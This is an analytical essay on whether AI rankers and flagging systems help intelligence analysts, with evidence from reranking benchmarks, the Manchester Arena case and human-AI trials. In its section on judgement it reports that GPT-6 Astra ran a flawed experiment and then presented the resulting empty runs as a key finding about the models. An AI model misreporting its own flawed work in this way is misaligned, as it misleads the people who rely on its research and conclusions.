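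An average over several tests can also hide large differences between them. In *Re³Rank*, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) tested rankers on nine collections of questions and passages. They used NDCG@10, which scores the top ten results, gives more credit for relevant items nearer the top, and reaches 100 for a perfect order. One version of their ranker averaged 82.5, but it scored 97.8 on questions that combine facts from Wikipedia and only 34.5 on questions about detective stories, where the evidence is scattered through a long narrative. Of the nine collections, the detective stories are probably the most like an intelligence file.

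Measuring recall separately for each source, language and type of target would help, but an agency may have too few known examples of the rarest kinds to tell 10% recall from 40%.

### Language models as rankers

A language model can rank items without training on analysts' marks. It can score them one at a time, compare them in pairs or put a whole list in order. The number of pairs grows quickly, and 50 items already make 1,225. Reading a whole list lets the model compare all the items together, but it can read only a limited amount of text at once. A common solution is a sliding window. With 100 items, the model sorts the bottom 20, moves up ten places, sorts the 20 items there, and so on until it reaches the top in nine steps.

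Reading a million messages this way would still be too slow, so a fast search first picks out a few dozen or a few hundred candidates, and the language model reorders only those. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the first search supplied 50 passages for each question and ranked 62% of the relevant ones in its top three. Reordering the passages with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol raised this to 79%. The ranker that Yan and colleagues built from a much smaller open model, with 4 billion parameters, reached 77%. It writes out its reasoning about the question and the passages, and a second copy of the model then scores each passage by how much of its internal attention goes from the reasoning to that passage. An agency that can't send secret material to an outside company could run a model of this size on its own machines and get rankings nearly as good, at least on questions like these.

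These percentages leave out any relevant passage that the first search failed to find. In *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026), where the task was to identify something from a half-remembered description, the first search placed the right document in its top 1,000 for about 81% of 100 practice queries. Reordering could not help with the other 19%, just as no later threshold can recover a pair of records lost at blocking. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* found that much larger models did not overcome this limit. On a set of beauty products, models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters did no better than the simple baseline, to within statistical error.

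When the first search finds the right item, a capable model can improve its ranking a great deal, but a weak one can make it worse. The half-remembered descriptions task used reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right document comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The first search averaged 0.30. Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters raised this to 0.51, while the version with 1 billion lowered it to 0.09.

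Other results from 2026 conflict. In *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026), language models improved the ranking of NASA datasets without any training for the task. A smaller ranker trained on NASA examples was competitive when trained well, but a poor choice of training method made it worse than no reranking. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 20 set-ups on 93 queries from mixed subjects and found that a language model ordering whole lists did worse than older, smaller rankers. Several newer specialised rankers also did worse, which the paper attributes to their being tuned for a different style of query. A test with only 93 queries isn't strong evidence against language models in general, but it is a good reason for an agency to test a new ranker on its own material before replacing an old one.

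Two rankers with similar test scores may also differ substantially in which items they put at the top of the list, as *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) found. If two allied agencies ranked the same messages with equally good software, their analysts could start the day reading different messages.

### The order of the input

When a language model ranks a whole list, the order in which it reads the items affects the result. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three small open models the same 25 films or books in 20 different orders. They removed all randomness from the models' output, so any change in the ranking came from the shuffling. On average, two rankings of the same items put 15% to 21% of pairs in a different order.

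A method can do well on relevance tests and still rank items inconsistently. One method that corrects for input order put a relevant item in the top five more often than any other method in the study, for every model and both datasets. Yet its rankings disagreed on 44% to 47% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. The most consistent method picks the best item, removes it, reshuffles the rest and repeats. It cut disagreement to between 8% and 12%, but it needs 25 passes through the model instead of one.

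The direction of the bias varies too. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, found that rankers did worse when the relevant passage came late in the input. In one model that Bito and colleagues tested, early items were less likely to reach the top five. So an agency can't fix the problem with one standard adjustment.

Qiao and colleagues suspect two causes of rankers' sensitivity to passage order: the design of language models gives extra weight to the beginning of a text, and the relevant passages in the training examples were usually near the start. They moved passages around in the training data and gave more weight to movements between positions that the model had tended to neglect. Shuffling the input lowered the NDCG@10 scores of two existing rankers by 1.3 and 1.8 points, but lowered the retrained ranker's score by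 only 0.4. The retrained ranker did somewhat worse than one of the existing rankers when the relevant passage was already among the first three.

Reversing the order of the input to a ranker called ResRank lowered its score by over six points on average. *ResRank* (2026) argues that this matters less in practice because the first search already delivers the candidates in rough order of relevance. That is fair for a web search, but it may not hold for an agency that feeds in messages as they arrive, since the most important one could be anywhere in the batch.

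An agency might also use AI to send each message to one of many desks. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that choose one option from a list, and all ten were sensitive to the list's order. When an answer counted only if it was right in every order tried, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with 151. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the researchers tried as many orders as there were options, so a question with 151 options had far more chances to be answered wrong. They also found that the order can't affect the choice if the model processes each option separately, alongside the question but without seeing the other options. Applying this method to a model they had already trained lowered its average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

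Even a ranker with none of these faults would only sort items by how well they fit a question. Deciding what matters most in a body of material takes judgement, and the leading models are still weaker at tasks that need it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published a month earlier, found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgement. The tasks did not involve intelligence work, and choosing a study's main result differs from ranking messages, but one mistake shows what can go wrong. While running an experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer,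 so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it then treated those failures as a key finding about the models.

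## Why rank data for analysts instead of predicting who is dangerous?

In their 2020 study for GCHQ, Babuta and colleagues advised against building systems to predict what an individual will do, such as carry out an attack, because they thought it neither feasible nor desirable. They recommended augmented intelligence instead, in which software flags items and a person reviews them.

### From overload to flagging

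Their argument starts with information overload, which they call perhaps the greatest technical challenge facing the UK's national security community. Besides the volume of data, analysts must deal with communications that are now spread over many services, encryption that hides much of the content, and messages whose sender is often hard to establish. Some automation is therefore unavoidable, but which kind to use is still an open question.

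One option is behavioural analytics, which forecasts what individuals will do. It might identify an employee who is about to leak secrets, a foreigner who could be persuaded to become an agent, or a terrorist before an attack. To predict attacks, a model has to learn from past cases which features distinguish attackers from everyone else. There are far fewer cases of terrorism than of other violent crime, and the attackers differ widely in their backgrounds, behaviour, motives and what finally led them to act. Babuta and colleagues quote John Monahan, an expert on assessing the risk of violence, who wrote in 2011 that researchers had largely failed to find valid risk factors for terrorism beyond trivial ones. Without valid factors, he concluded, "the individual risk assessment of terrorism is impossible". Most of the people flagged by even a good model would be harmless, because attackers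 are so rare.

A statistical model gives weight only to features that mattered in past cases. Suppose the shipping agent in the missile case has just sold his house and sent his children abroad. If no earlier smuggler did that, the model will give it no weight, though an analyst would want to know why he did it. Babuta and colleagues feared that software would screen out such details because they had no statistical significance in old data. They concluded that judging what somebody intends, or whether their state of mind has changed, requires some human judgement.

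Ranking messages largely avoids the shortage of examples that makes it hard to predict who is dangerous. No agency has thousands of past attackers to learn from, but analysts can mark thousands of messages as relevant or irrelevant during their ordinary work. A ranker can learn from those marks and be checked against the next batch. Jo Cavan and Paul Killworth of GCHQ made a similar distinction in a 2019 essay for about:intel, an online forum on surveillance. They expected AI to do best on narrow, well-defined problems with full data and feedback, such as sorting seized computer files for images of child abuse. They expected poor results where wider context is essential or the past is a bad guide to the future, which they admitted is often the case in national security.

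Ranking can miss context too. A model trained on old marks can put the message about the house sale at the bottom of the list, for the same reason a risk model would ignore it. Babuta and colleagues' recommendation reduces the harm from such a mistake, since ranking produces no conclusion about the man, but an analyst may still never see the message.

### Formulas against professionals

Much research seems to contradict the case for human judgement. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical predictions with those that professionals make from experience. Babuta and colleagues acknowledge that studies since then, in many disciplines, have typically found statistical forecasts more accurate than unstructured professional judgement. If that holds for intelligence, an agency that leaves forecasts to its analysts is using the less accurate method.

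One of several arguments for ranking data instead of predicting who is dangerous is that accuracy averaged over a group is misleading when the question is about one person. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an analyst who judges one person also has an error rate, which usually goes unmeasured. If a formula is right more often than analysts over a thousand cases, an agency that follows it will make fewer mistakes.

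Another argument is that assessments of violence risk work better when they include professional judgement than when they rely on statistics alone. That would support combining software with an analyst, but the research concerns criminal offenders, and assessors can learn from their reoffending. One of the two studies cited for the claim examined how much assessors of sexual violence agreed with one another, not whether they were right.

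Babuta and colleagues also cite a 2020 project in which many research teams used machine learning and a rich dataset to try to predict how people's lives would turn out. The best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark. This is good evidence that complicated models can fail to predict individual lives, but it is no evidence that a person would have done better.

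Formulas predict well when there are many similar cases with known outcomes. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, mentions that the agency once observed the Soviets using machine learning to assess quickly how serious a burn was. Burns are common, and the patient's progress soon shows whether the estimate was right. Terrorist attacks are rare, and it doesn't soon become clear whether a prediction about an attacker was right, so Meehl's findings don't show that a formula would work for them. But analysts have the same few attacks to learn from, and none of this is evidence that they predict attackers well either.

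The stronger reason for flagging is that an analyst can find out more, while a formula has to make its forecast from the data it has. An analyst who doubts a flag can ask a foreign service, talk to the local police or start an investigation. This helps an agency only if someone follows up on the flag in time.

### The flag on Salman Abedi

On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi set off a bomb at the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people. MI5, the UK's domestic security service, had twice made him a "subject of interest", meaning a person it investigates as a possible threat to national security, first in 2014 and again for a single day in 2015. It closed his file both times, and the first time it judged that he posed a low residual risk. By 2017 MI5 had about 3,000 active subjects of interest and more than 20,000 closed ones.

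MI5 had an automated process to check closed files for signs of renewed activity. *Attacks in London and Manchester*, Anderson's (2017) independent assessment of the internal reviews by MI5 and the police, disclosed that this process had identified Abedi as one of a small number of people who merited another look. BBC News' *Manchester Arena attack 'could have been stopped'* puts the number at "a few dozen". MI5 had already arranged a meeting to consider them on 31 May, but the attack came nine days before it.

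According to the later public inquiry into the bombing (Saunders, 2023, *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3*), the process, called CLEMATIS, flagged Abedi because his circumstances met one of its preset triggers. MI5 noted the flag on 3 March, 80 days before the attack, along with flags on a significant number of other closed subjects. A team reviewed them individually. The meeting was to consider whether Abedi should move to a second process, DAFFODIL, which might have led to further enquiries.

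Saunders, a retired judge who heard much of the evidence in secret, saw no reason to believe that a faster process would have prevented the attack, and he did not count the delay as a missed opportunity. An MI5 witness told him that the flag contained nothing new, since investigators had already considered the same information, and that the second process would only have provided a "fresh pair of eyes". But Saunders thought the software had correctly flagged a man who was worth another look, and he urged MI5 to put more time and energy into such tools.

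Saunders did find a missed opportunity in how officers handled two pieces of intelligence about Abedi in the months before the attack. Anderson had reported in 2017 that MI5 took them at the time to concern ordinary crime or something innocent, but the officers who dealt with them told the inquiry they had seen a possible link to terrorism. One officer thought the second piece might be pressing but didn't write the report that day, and because of the delay MI5 missed the chance to take an important investigative step. Saunders found a real possibility that this step would have produced useful intelligence. It might have led officers to follow Abedi, on his return from Libya, to the car where he kept the explosive. Better ranking would not have helped here, because the intelligence had already reached an officer who suspected it was important.

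The evidence on review capacity is mixed. An officer in MI5's north-west team said that the team was "struggling to cope" in 2017 and had trouble finding time for new leads or for intelligence on closed subjects. But Saunders accepted MI5's evidence that pressure on resources had not caused any of the missed opportunities in Abedi's case, so the case doesn't prove that more reviewers would have stopped him. It still shows that a correct flag can wait almost three months when a system handles flags in batches, and that delay could matter a great deal when the flag brings new information.

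The workload has probably grown since. By November 2021 MI5 had more than 40,000 closed subjects, so reviewers would have had about twice as many people to consider if the triggers and the rate of flagging had stayed the same. Anderson reported plans to improve the process with more bulk data and information from neighbourhood police. The added data might make the flags more accurate but could also produce more of them.

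One attacker on a list is also poor evidence of how good the list is. Judging it requires knowing how many of the other people it flagged were dangerous and which dangerous people it left out. Khalid Masood, who killed five people at Westminster two months before the Manchester bombing, was also a closed subject, and MI5 did not detect his return to extremism at all. Khuram Butt, one of the three London Bridge attackers, was under active investigation for almost two years, but the investigation did not reveal his plan. Anderson also warns that judging only by completed attacks can make closed subjects look more dangerous than active ones. The plotters were under active investigation in the great majority of the 20 Islamist plots foiled over the previous four years.

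### Is a list of people a prediction?

CLEMATIS flagged people rather than messages, which is hard to distinguish from predicting who is dangerous. MI5 presumably chose the triggers because it thought they were associated with a return to terrorism, so the system in effect rated anyone who met a trigger as a higher risk than someone who did not.

MI5 also makes such predictions without software. When its staff close a file, they rate the person's residual risk as high, medium, low or none, based on how likely the person is to re-engage and how much harm could follow. They rated Abedi low risk, and they were wrong. An agency with 20,000 closed files and a limited number of investigators has to make these forecasts, with or without software.

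If the software flags a man because he tried to buy a gun, a reviewer can find out whether he did, but a score for dangerousness alone gives the reviewer nothing to look up. Anderson made a related distinction in a 2019 follow-up report, which Babuta and colleagues quote. He was more optimistic than they were about behavioural analytics, and thought it might even discover suspects unknown to the authorities. Some of the signs he had in mind occur just before an attack, such as trying to obtain firearms or researching methods. He thought more general signs, such as personal frustrations, might be useful in assessing people already under suspicion.

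Flags tied to events still depend on a theory about which events matter. Monahan's finding is as much a problem for that theory as for a risk score, because if nobody has found valid risk factors for terrorism, the triggers are partly guesswork. Babuta and colleagues add that software trained on historical data may reveal only threats that resemble earlier ones. The argument for flags is that a bad trigger wastes some of a reviewer's time, while a bad forecast could put an innocent person on a watchlist. That argument holds only if a flag has no effect until somebody has reviewed it. If the flag stays on the file after the reviewer dismisses it, the next reviewer may take it as a reason for suspicion.

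The objection therefore applies most strongly to systems that combine many features into one score per person, whatever the agency calls them. A ranked list of documents is much less open to it because ranking documents involves no forecast about anyone.

### Does machine reading intrude on privacy?

Ranking may also protect privacy, which gives agencies another reason to prefer it. If software picks the 1,000 messages most likely to matter out of a million, no person reads the other 999,000. With more precise selection, analysts might also read fewer messages from people unconnected to the investigation.

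The opposing view is that the intrusion comes from collecting, storing and processing the data, whether a person or a machine does it. Babuta and colleagues report that this has long been the position in European human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights treats the right to private life as engaged when a state collects, stores and filters material, even without human intervention. English courts have been slower to find that the interference is more than minor.

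The campaign group Liberty and the UK government argued for the two views in a case that Liberty brought and the High Court ruled on in 2019. Both sides accepted that every stage interfered with privacy to some extent. The government argued that there was no "meaningful" intrusion until it selected data for examination, a position Liberty called "dangerous and artificial". The ranking above intrudes meaningfully on the senders of 1,000 messages in the government's view, but affects the senders of all million in Liberty's.

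Some critics think machine analysis violates privacy more than a simple search does. Ronja Kniep, whom Babuta and colleagues quote, argues that if automatically collecting and storing data already violates privacy, analysing it with an algorithm that goes beyond keywords must violate it even more. This is persuasive when the software creates new information. If it links a message to the sender's travel records and adds him to a network of contacts, the agency has new information about him, even though nobody has read the message. If it only gives the message a score of 0.02 and keeps nothing else, little has changed for the sender.

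Making analysis easier can also lead agencies to do more of it. Babuta and colleagues note that AI may let agencies process material that they previously lacked the staff or technology to examine. An agency could then read fewer messages per investigation but analyse data about more people. They add that even slightly intrusive machine analysis can lead to more serious intrusion if a wrong result prompts action against the wrong person.

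They don't settle the dispute, but they say agencies shouldn't assume that automated processing is less intrusive than human review. The UK's safeguards also fit systems that analysts query better than systems that recommend data unprompted. GCHQ's analysts must write a statement explaining why each query of bulk data is necessary and proportionate, and IPCO, the oversight body, found in its 2018 report that these statements met the required standard. When a recommender sorts through new messages overnight and suggests some to each analyst, there is no query for the analyst to justify. Babuta and colleagues point out that authorisation generally focuses on how agencies collect data, not on what they later do with it. They want agencies to reassess whether the intrusion is justified each time they apply AI to data they already hold.

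### A term that suits the seller

The phrase "augmented intelligence" also helps to sell software. Babuta and colleagues support their use of it with a long quotation from Paula Kift of Palantir, whose 2019 essay for about:intel opens by calling AI overrated. A company that sells tools for human analysts has an interest in saying that human analysts are indispensable. The term also reassures buyers. Cressida Dick, then head of London's Metropolitan Police, said in 2020 that she preferred it to "artificial intelligence", partly because it was closer to what the public would expect and accept.

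Kift's argument has some substance despite her commercial motive. She argues that intelligence targets are skilled and determined to avoid detection, so they will do things that a model's designers did not foresee, and the model will give no sign that anything is missing. She also concedes that analysts misread data and make poor decisions, which her kind of software doesn't fix.

Other parts of Kift's argument have held up less well. Kift relies on a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. He gives the right answers but understands none of them, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. Even if he was right, an agency mainly needs to know how often the answers are correct, and a ranker that put the right email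 first would be useful even if it understood nothing.

Cavan and Killworth make a similar case for human judgement from inside GCHQ. But GCHQ is hardly neutral either, and it commissioned the study by Babuta and colleagues. Buyers would do better to ignore the label and check whether the software gives an analyst evidence to read or a conclusion to approve.

### Does the argument survive the software of 2026?

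Babuta and colleagues concluded that AI could not replace human judgement in any use they had identified. The CIA has since had AI write an intelligence report, so their conclusion is out of date as a description of what software can produce. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* says that the agency's planned AI coworkers will also help to verify findings, though Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, stressed that humans would continue to make the important decisions. Defense One adds that the CIA plans for its employees to eventually run teams of AI agents. An analyst running such a team would spend less time reading evidence and more time reading software's conclusions about it.

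In *Emergent Intelligence*, published in *Studies in Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) describe three phases of AI use. AI begins as a tool that automates routine work while officers verify its output. It then becomes a collaborator that combines sources while officers guide the hypotheses. Finally, it becomes a "strategic partner" that independently monitors world events, develops strategies and finds opportunities to influence adversaries, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions.

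Grunspan is a retired CIA officer who ran its Digital Futures office, and the other two work there on AI and digital strategy. They acknowledge that their ideas depend on substantial advances in AI, so the essay is better evidence of ambition than of what works. It also shows how little a promise that humans will make the final decision can mean, since that promise covers both an analyst who reads 60 emails and writes an assessment and an officer who approves a strategy that software wrote.

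*AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't sit in on a foreign government's meetings or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they delegate both observation and interpretation to intelligence agencies. On this view, an agency that uses a ranker delegates part of the observation to software, because the ranking determines where the analyst looks first. If the agency has software draft its judgements, it delegates some of the interpretation too.

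This suggests a reason to keep human analysts however good the software becomes. A minister who doubts an assessment can ask the analyst what it is based on and what would change it. A model can generate answers to the same questions, but someone at the agency has to take responsibility for those answers, and they can't do that properly without having examined the evidence. Better models may still make agencies less willing to pay analysts to do this.

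Better models weaken the argument about context. The risk models that worried Babuta and colleagues used a fixed set of features, but a language model can read the shipping agent's whole file, including the remark about the house, and suggest why the remark might matter. The model may still misjudge what is important, as the leading models did in Epoch AI's tests in November 2026.

More capable models have hardly changed the argument from rarity, because they don't supply more past attackers to learn from. If MI5 asked a language model to rate how dangerous each of its closed subjects is, the model could give a fluent explanation for every rating, but MI5 would have very few attacks to check the ratings against.

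## Do analysts find more or judge better with this help?

Augmented intelligence is worth paying for only if analysts do better with a linked and ranked list than without one. They could find more of the relevant material in the time they have, or draw more accurate conclusions from it. A tool may achieve the first without the second, for instance if it shows an analyst the right email but the analyst misreads it. Few public experiments measure either effect, and the ones closest to intelligence work are small.

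### Linking documents with Jigsaw

Kang, Görg and Stasko (2009), in *Evaluating Visual Analytics Systems for Investigative Analysis*, tested Jigsaw, a program that shows which people, places and organisations appear together in a set of documents. Sixteen graduate students played the part of intelligence analysts. Each had 90 minutes to go through 50 short invented reports and work out a hidden plot to attack US airports with surface-to-air missiles. The reports were based on an exercise from a military intelligence college. Clues appeared in 23 of them, and the other 27 described unrelated suspicious events, such as a cocaine seizure in Florida.

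Four students worked on paper, four had computer files with keyword search, four had a reduced version of Jigsaw that highlighted names and places but showed no links, and four had the full program. Two outside raters marked the anonymised answers. They gave a point for each correct person, place or event, took one off for each wrong one, and graded a written account of the plot.

| Setting | Individual scores out of 100 | Average |
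|---|---|---|
| Paper | 23, 24, 65, 87 | 50 |
| Files with keyword search | 29, 42, 62, 67 | 50 |
| Highlighted names, no links | 15, 29, 52, 81 | 44 |
| Full Jigsaw | 58, 75, 90, 95 | 80 |

Kang and colleagues did not claim statistical significance, because they doubted that so few students could produce it. The result is still unlikely to be pure luck, since four students picked at random from the 16 would rank as high overall as the users of full Jigsaw only about 2% of the time. But those users also watched a training video three days earlier and had half an hour of practice, which may have made them keener or more confident. One student who used only paper scored 87, higher than two of the full Jigsaw users.

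*How can Visual Analytics Assist Investigative Analysis?*, the researchers' longer account of the experiment, suggests how the links helped. The two highest scorers, both with full Jigsaw, opened only 31 and 23 of the 50 reports but read all 23 that mattered. One of them identified a main plotter early and followed that name from report to report. A student whose software highlighted names but showed no links also opened 31 reports and missed many of the important ones. He began by searching for al-Qaeda, was still trying irrelevant search terms an hour later, and scored 15. Six of the 12 students without the full program said making connections was among the hardest parts of the task, and none of the students with it did.

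The experiment is evidence for linking, but it hardly tests ranking, because nearly half the reports were relevant, compared with one message in 5,000 in the missile example, and ten of the 16 students had time to open every report. It also doesn't show what happens when a link is wrong, as when software merges Petr Novak's records with his cousin's.

### Ranking reports with TIDE

A guide for intelligence analysts from CREST, a UK research centre on security threats, describes a British tool called TIDE that ranks reports. The analyst reads some reports and scores them for interest. The software then finds which features, such as the sender, the time or a place name, go with high scores, and ranks all the reports by those features. It is designed to err towards rating reports too high rather than too low, so that analysts miss fewer important ones.

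The test used more than 450 invented signals intelligence reports about terrorists planning an attack in a western European city. Most of the reports came from military police and civilians, which made the terrorists harder to find. The participants were postgraduate students from the University of Portsmouth and several people from Dstl.

Participants with TIDE scored only 18% to 22% of the reports themselves, compared with 65% for those without it, and took 59 minutes less on average. CREST compared their judgements with those of the expert who wrote the scenario. Across five levels of risk, accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 without the tool and from 0.63 to 0.88 with it, and reached 0.92 when participants also saw their group's scores. TIDE users were also more consistent with their own earlier scores, at 0.68 compared with 0.55 for the others, where 1 means perfect agreement.

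This is the most direct public evidence that ranking helps with both finding and judging, but it is hard to know how much weight to put on it. CREST doesn't give the number of participants. Its accuracy figure also counts every irrelevant report that a participant correctly dismissed, so people could score well mainly by setting aside police and civilian messages. CREST reports that TIDE users identified a greater share of the terrorists' messages, a statistically significant difference, but its guide doesn't give that share (the recall), which is the figure an agency would most want to know.

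### Opinions and time saved

Researchers have mostly asked working analysts what they think of newer tools, without measuring whether the tools improve their work. In *VisPile* (Coscia and Endert, 2025), six professional intelligence analysts gave feedback on software that uses a language model to help group documents and map relationships in them. In *SmartBook* (2023), ten others rated the usability of machine-drafted situation reports. Analysts' opinions matter because they won't use a tool they dislike, but those opinions don't show whether the tool makes them more accurate.

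One usability study accidentally produced some evidence about analysts' behaviour. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts tried a tool that helps identify crimes by the same offender, and they noticed that one of its charts was showing incorrect data. The researchers had to discard the results for that chart. The analysts were evidently checking what they saw, but catching one error is weak evidence of how many they would miss.

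Cybersecurity researchers have measured the effects of this help more extensively. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) tested an AI agent that sorted suspicious emails before people reviewed them. Participants who knew about its verdicts spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group did, with no clear change in their total time. A ranking should move attention to the items that deserve it, as happened here. In *Revealing the True Indicators* (2025), junior analysts picked out signs of hacking, such as malicious web domains, from written reports. When software suggested labels and explained them, the analysts' precision and recall improved and the time per report fell by 43%. But deciding whether a domain is malicious is more like solving a puzzle than judging what a foreign government intends.

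Time savings are the easiest benefit to measure, but they can be misleading on their own. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes a test in which two analysts assessed 20 start-ups that had applied for investment. With AI-written reports, the time per application fell from about 45 minutes to 19, and half of that remaining time went on checking and correcting the software's work. The researchers did not compare the analysts' conclusions, so the faster assessments may have been better, worse or the same.

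### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most striking claim of benefit comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System. The system applies image recognition to data from satellites and other sensors, highlights images for intelligence analysts to review, and passes proposed targets up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used it to match the performance of the unit that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, with about 20 people in its targeting cell compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

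This compares two organisations about two decades apart, and satellites and communications changed in that time. The corps developed its methods in exercises against practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell faced an enemy who was trying to hide. The headcounts may also cover different work, because at least 21 companies helped develop the system and their staff are presumably not among the 20. An experiment would instead give similar teams the same targets, let only some of them use Maven, and count how many targets each team found and how many it got wrong.

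Even if Maven produced the whole saving, ranking and image recognition might account for little of it. Without the system, soldiers had to collect data, ask for permission and match weapons to targets largely by hand. Putting those steps into one program would save a lot of labour even if the software never highlighted an image.

Probasco set out to explain how the army built Maven, not to measure how well it works. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one exercise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats the staffing comparison but cites Probasco for it, so it is not independent evidence. The hundredfold difference in staffing is large enough that some of the saving is probably real, but it doesn't show whether 20 people with Maven choose targets more accurately.

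### Breast screening, where the truth comes out

Medicine has much stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI group had 53,043 women and the other group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

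In standard screening, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Doctors call this measure sensitivity, which is the same as recall. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

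Gommers and colleagues could calculate sensitivity because they also counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI did not raise this rate by more than 20%, and the data ruled out a rise of more than about 18%.

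Those rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers and missed about 82 with AI, compared with about 260 found and 93 missed without it. Sensitivity therefore improved mostly because screening found more cancers, and only a little because fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening round.

An intelligence agency could not easily run such a trial, mainly because it seldom learns whether its analysts were right. A biopsy soon shows whether a suspicious area is cancer, and many missed cancers later cause symptoms. But if an analyst passes over the shipping agent's email, the agency may never discover the mistake and so can't count it. Analysts' questions and data also vary more than radiologists' do, and the people they investigate may change their behaviour to evade the software.

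The Swedish software was also used in a less risky way than most intelligence triage. One radiologist instead of two read an examination with a low score, whereas nobody may read a message that scores below an agency's threshold. No agency has the staff to read everything once, but it could use scores, as in Sweden, to choose which items above the threshold should go to a second analyst.

### Two together against the better one alone

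The Swedish trial compared radiologists with and without AI. It had no group in which the software read the images alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well they did together.

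The differences below are in Hedges' g, a measure for comparing such different experiments. It is roughly the gap between two average results divided by the usual spread of individual results. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The results varied enormously between experiments and depended heavily on which was better alone, people or the AI. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

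Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from an earlier study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

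This is a warning for agencies that ask analysts to check links, because the analyst and the software are then answering the same question, such as whether two records describe the same man. If the software matches records better than the analyst does, having the analyst check every link could make the results worse than the software's alone, though still better than the analyst's alone.

The meta-analysis is less informative about ranking, where the software selects what to read and the analyst works out what it means. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. These combinations did slightly better than either alone, by 0.22 on average, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out any task that people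 or AI could not do alone, which would exclude reading a million messages.

A lack of feedback may explain some of the poor results. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12). They did slightly worse in the rest (−0.17), though either result could be chance. The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers, with the combination clearly doing worse without feedback (−0.31) and tending to do better with it (0.30).

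Berger and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that no experiment in the set varied feedback directly. They also expect feedback to help less when it is late or unreliable, as it usually is in intelligence work. If they are right, analysts are like the participants who never saw the answers, and explanations alone might not help them.

### Letting the machine decide the clear cases

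*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment that separates the benefit of dividing cases between people and AI from the benefit of showing people the AI's assessment. Members of the US public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned money for correct answers and saw the right answer after each judgment. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated its estimates.

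In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's estimate. They did worse than the AI when it was confident and better when it was unsure. On statements the AI rated at 50%, which is no better than a guess, they were right 62% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design several ways of dividing the work between people and the AI, then tested them on a new group who judged 40 statements each. When the work was divided, the AI decided the statements it was confident about, roughly those it rated below a third or above two-thirds, and people decided the rest.

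| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

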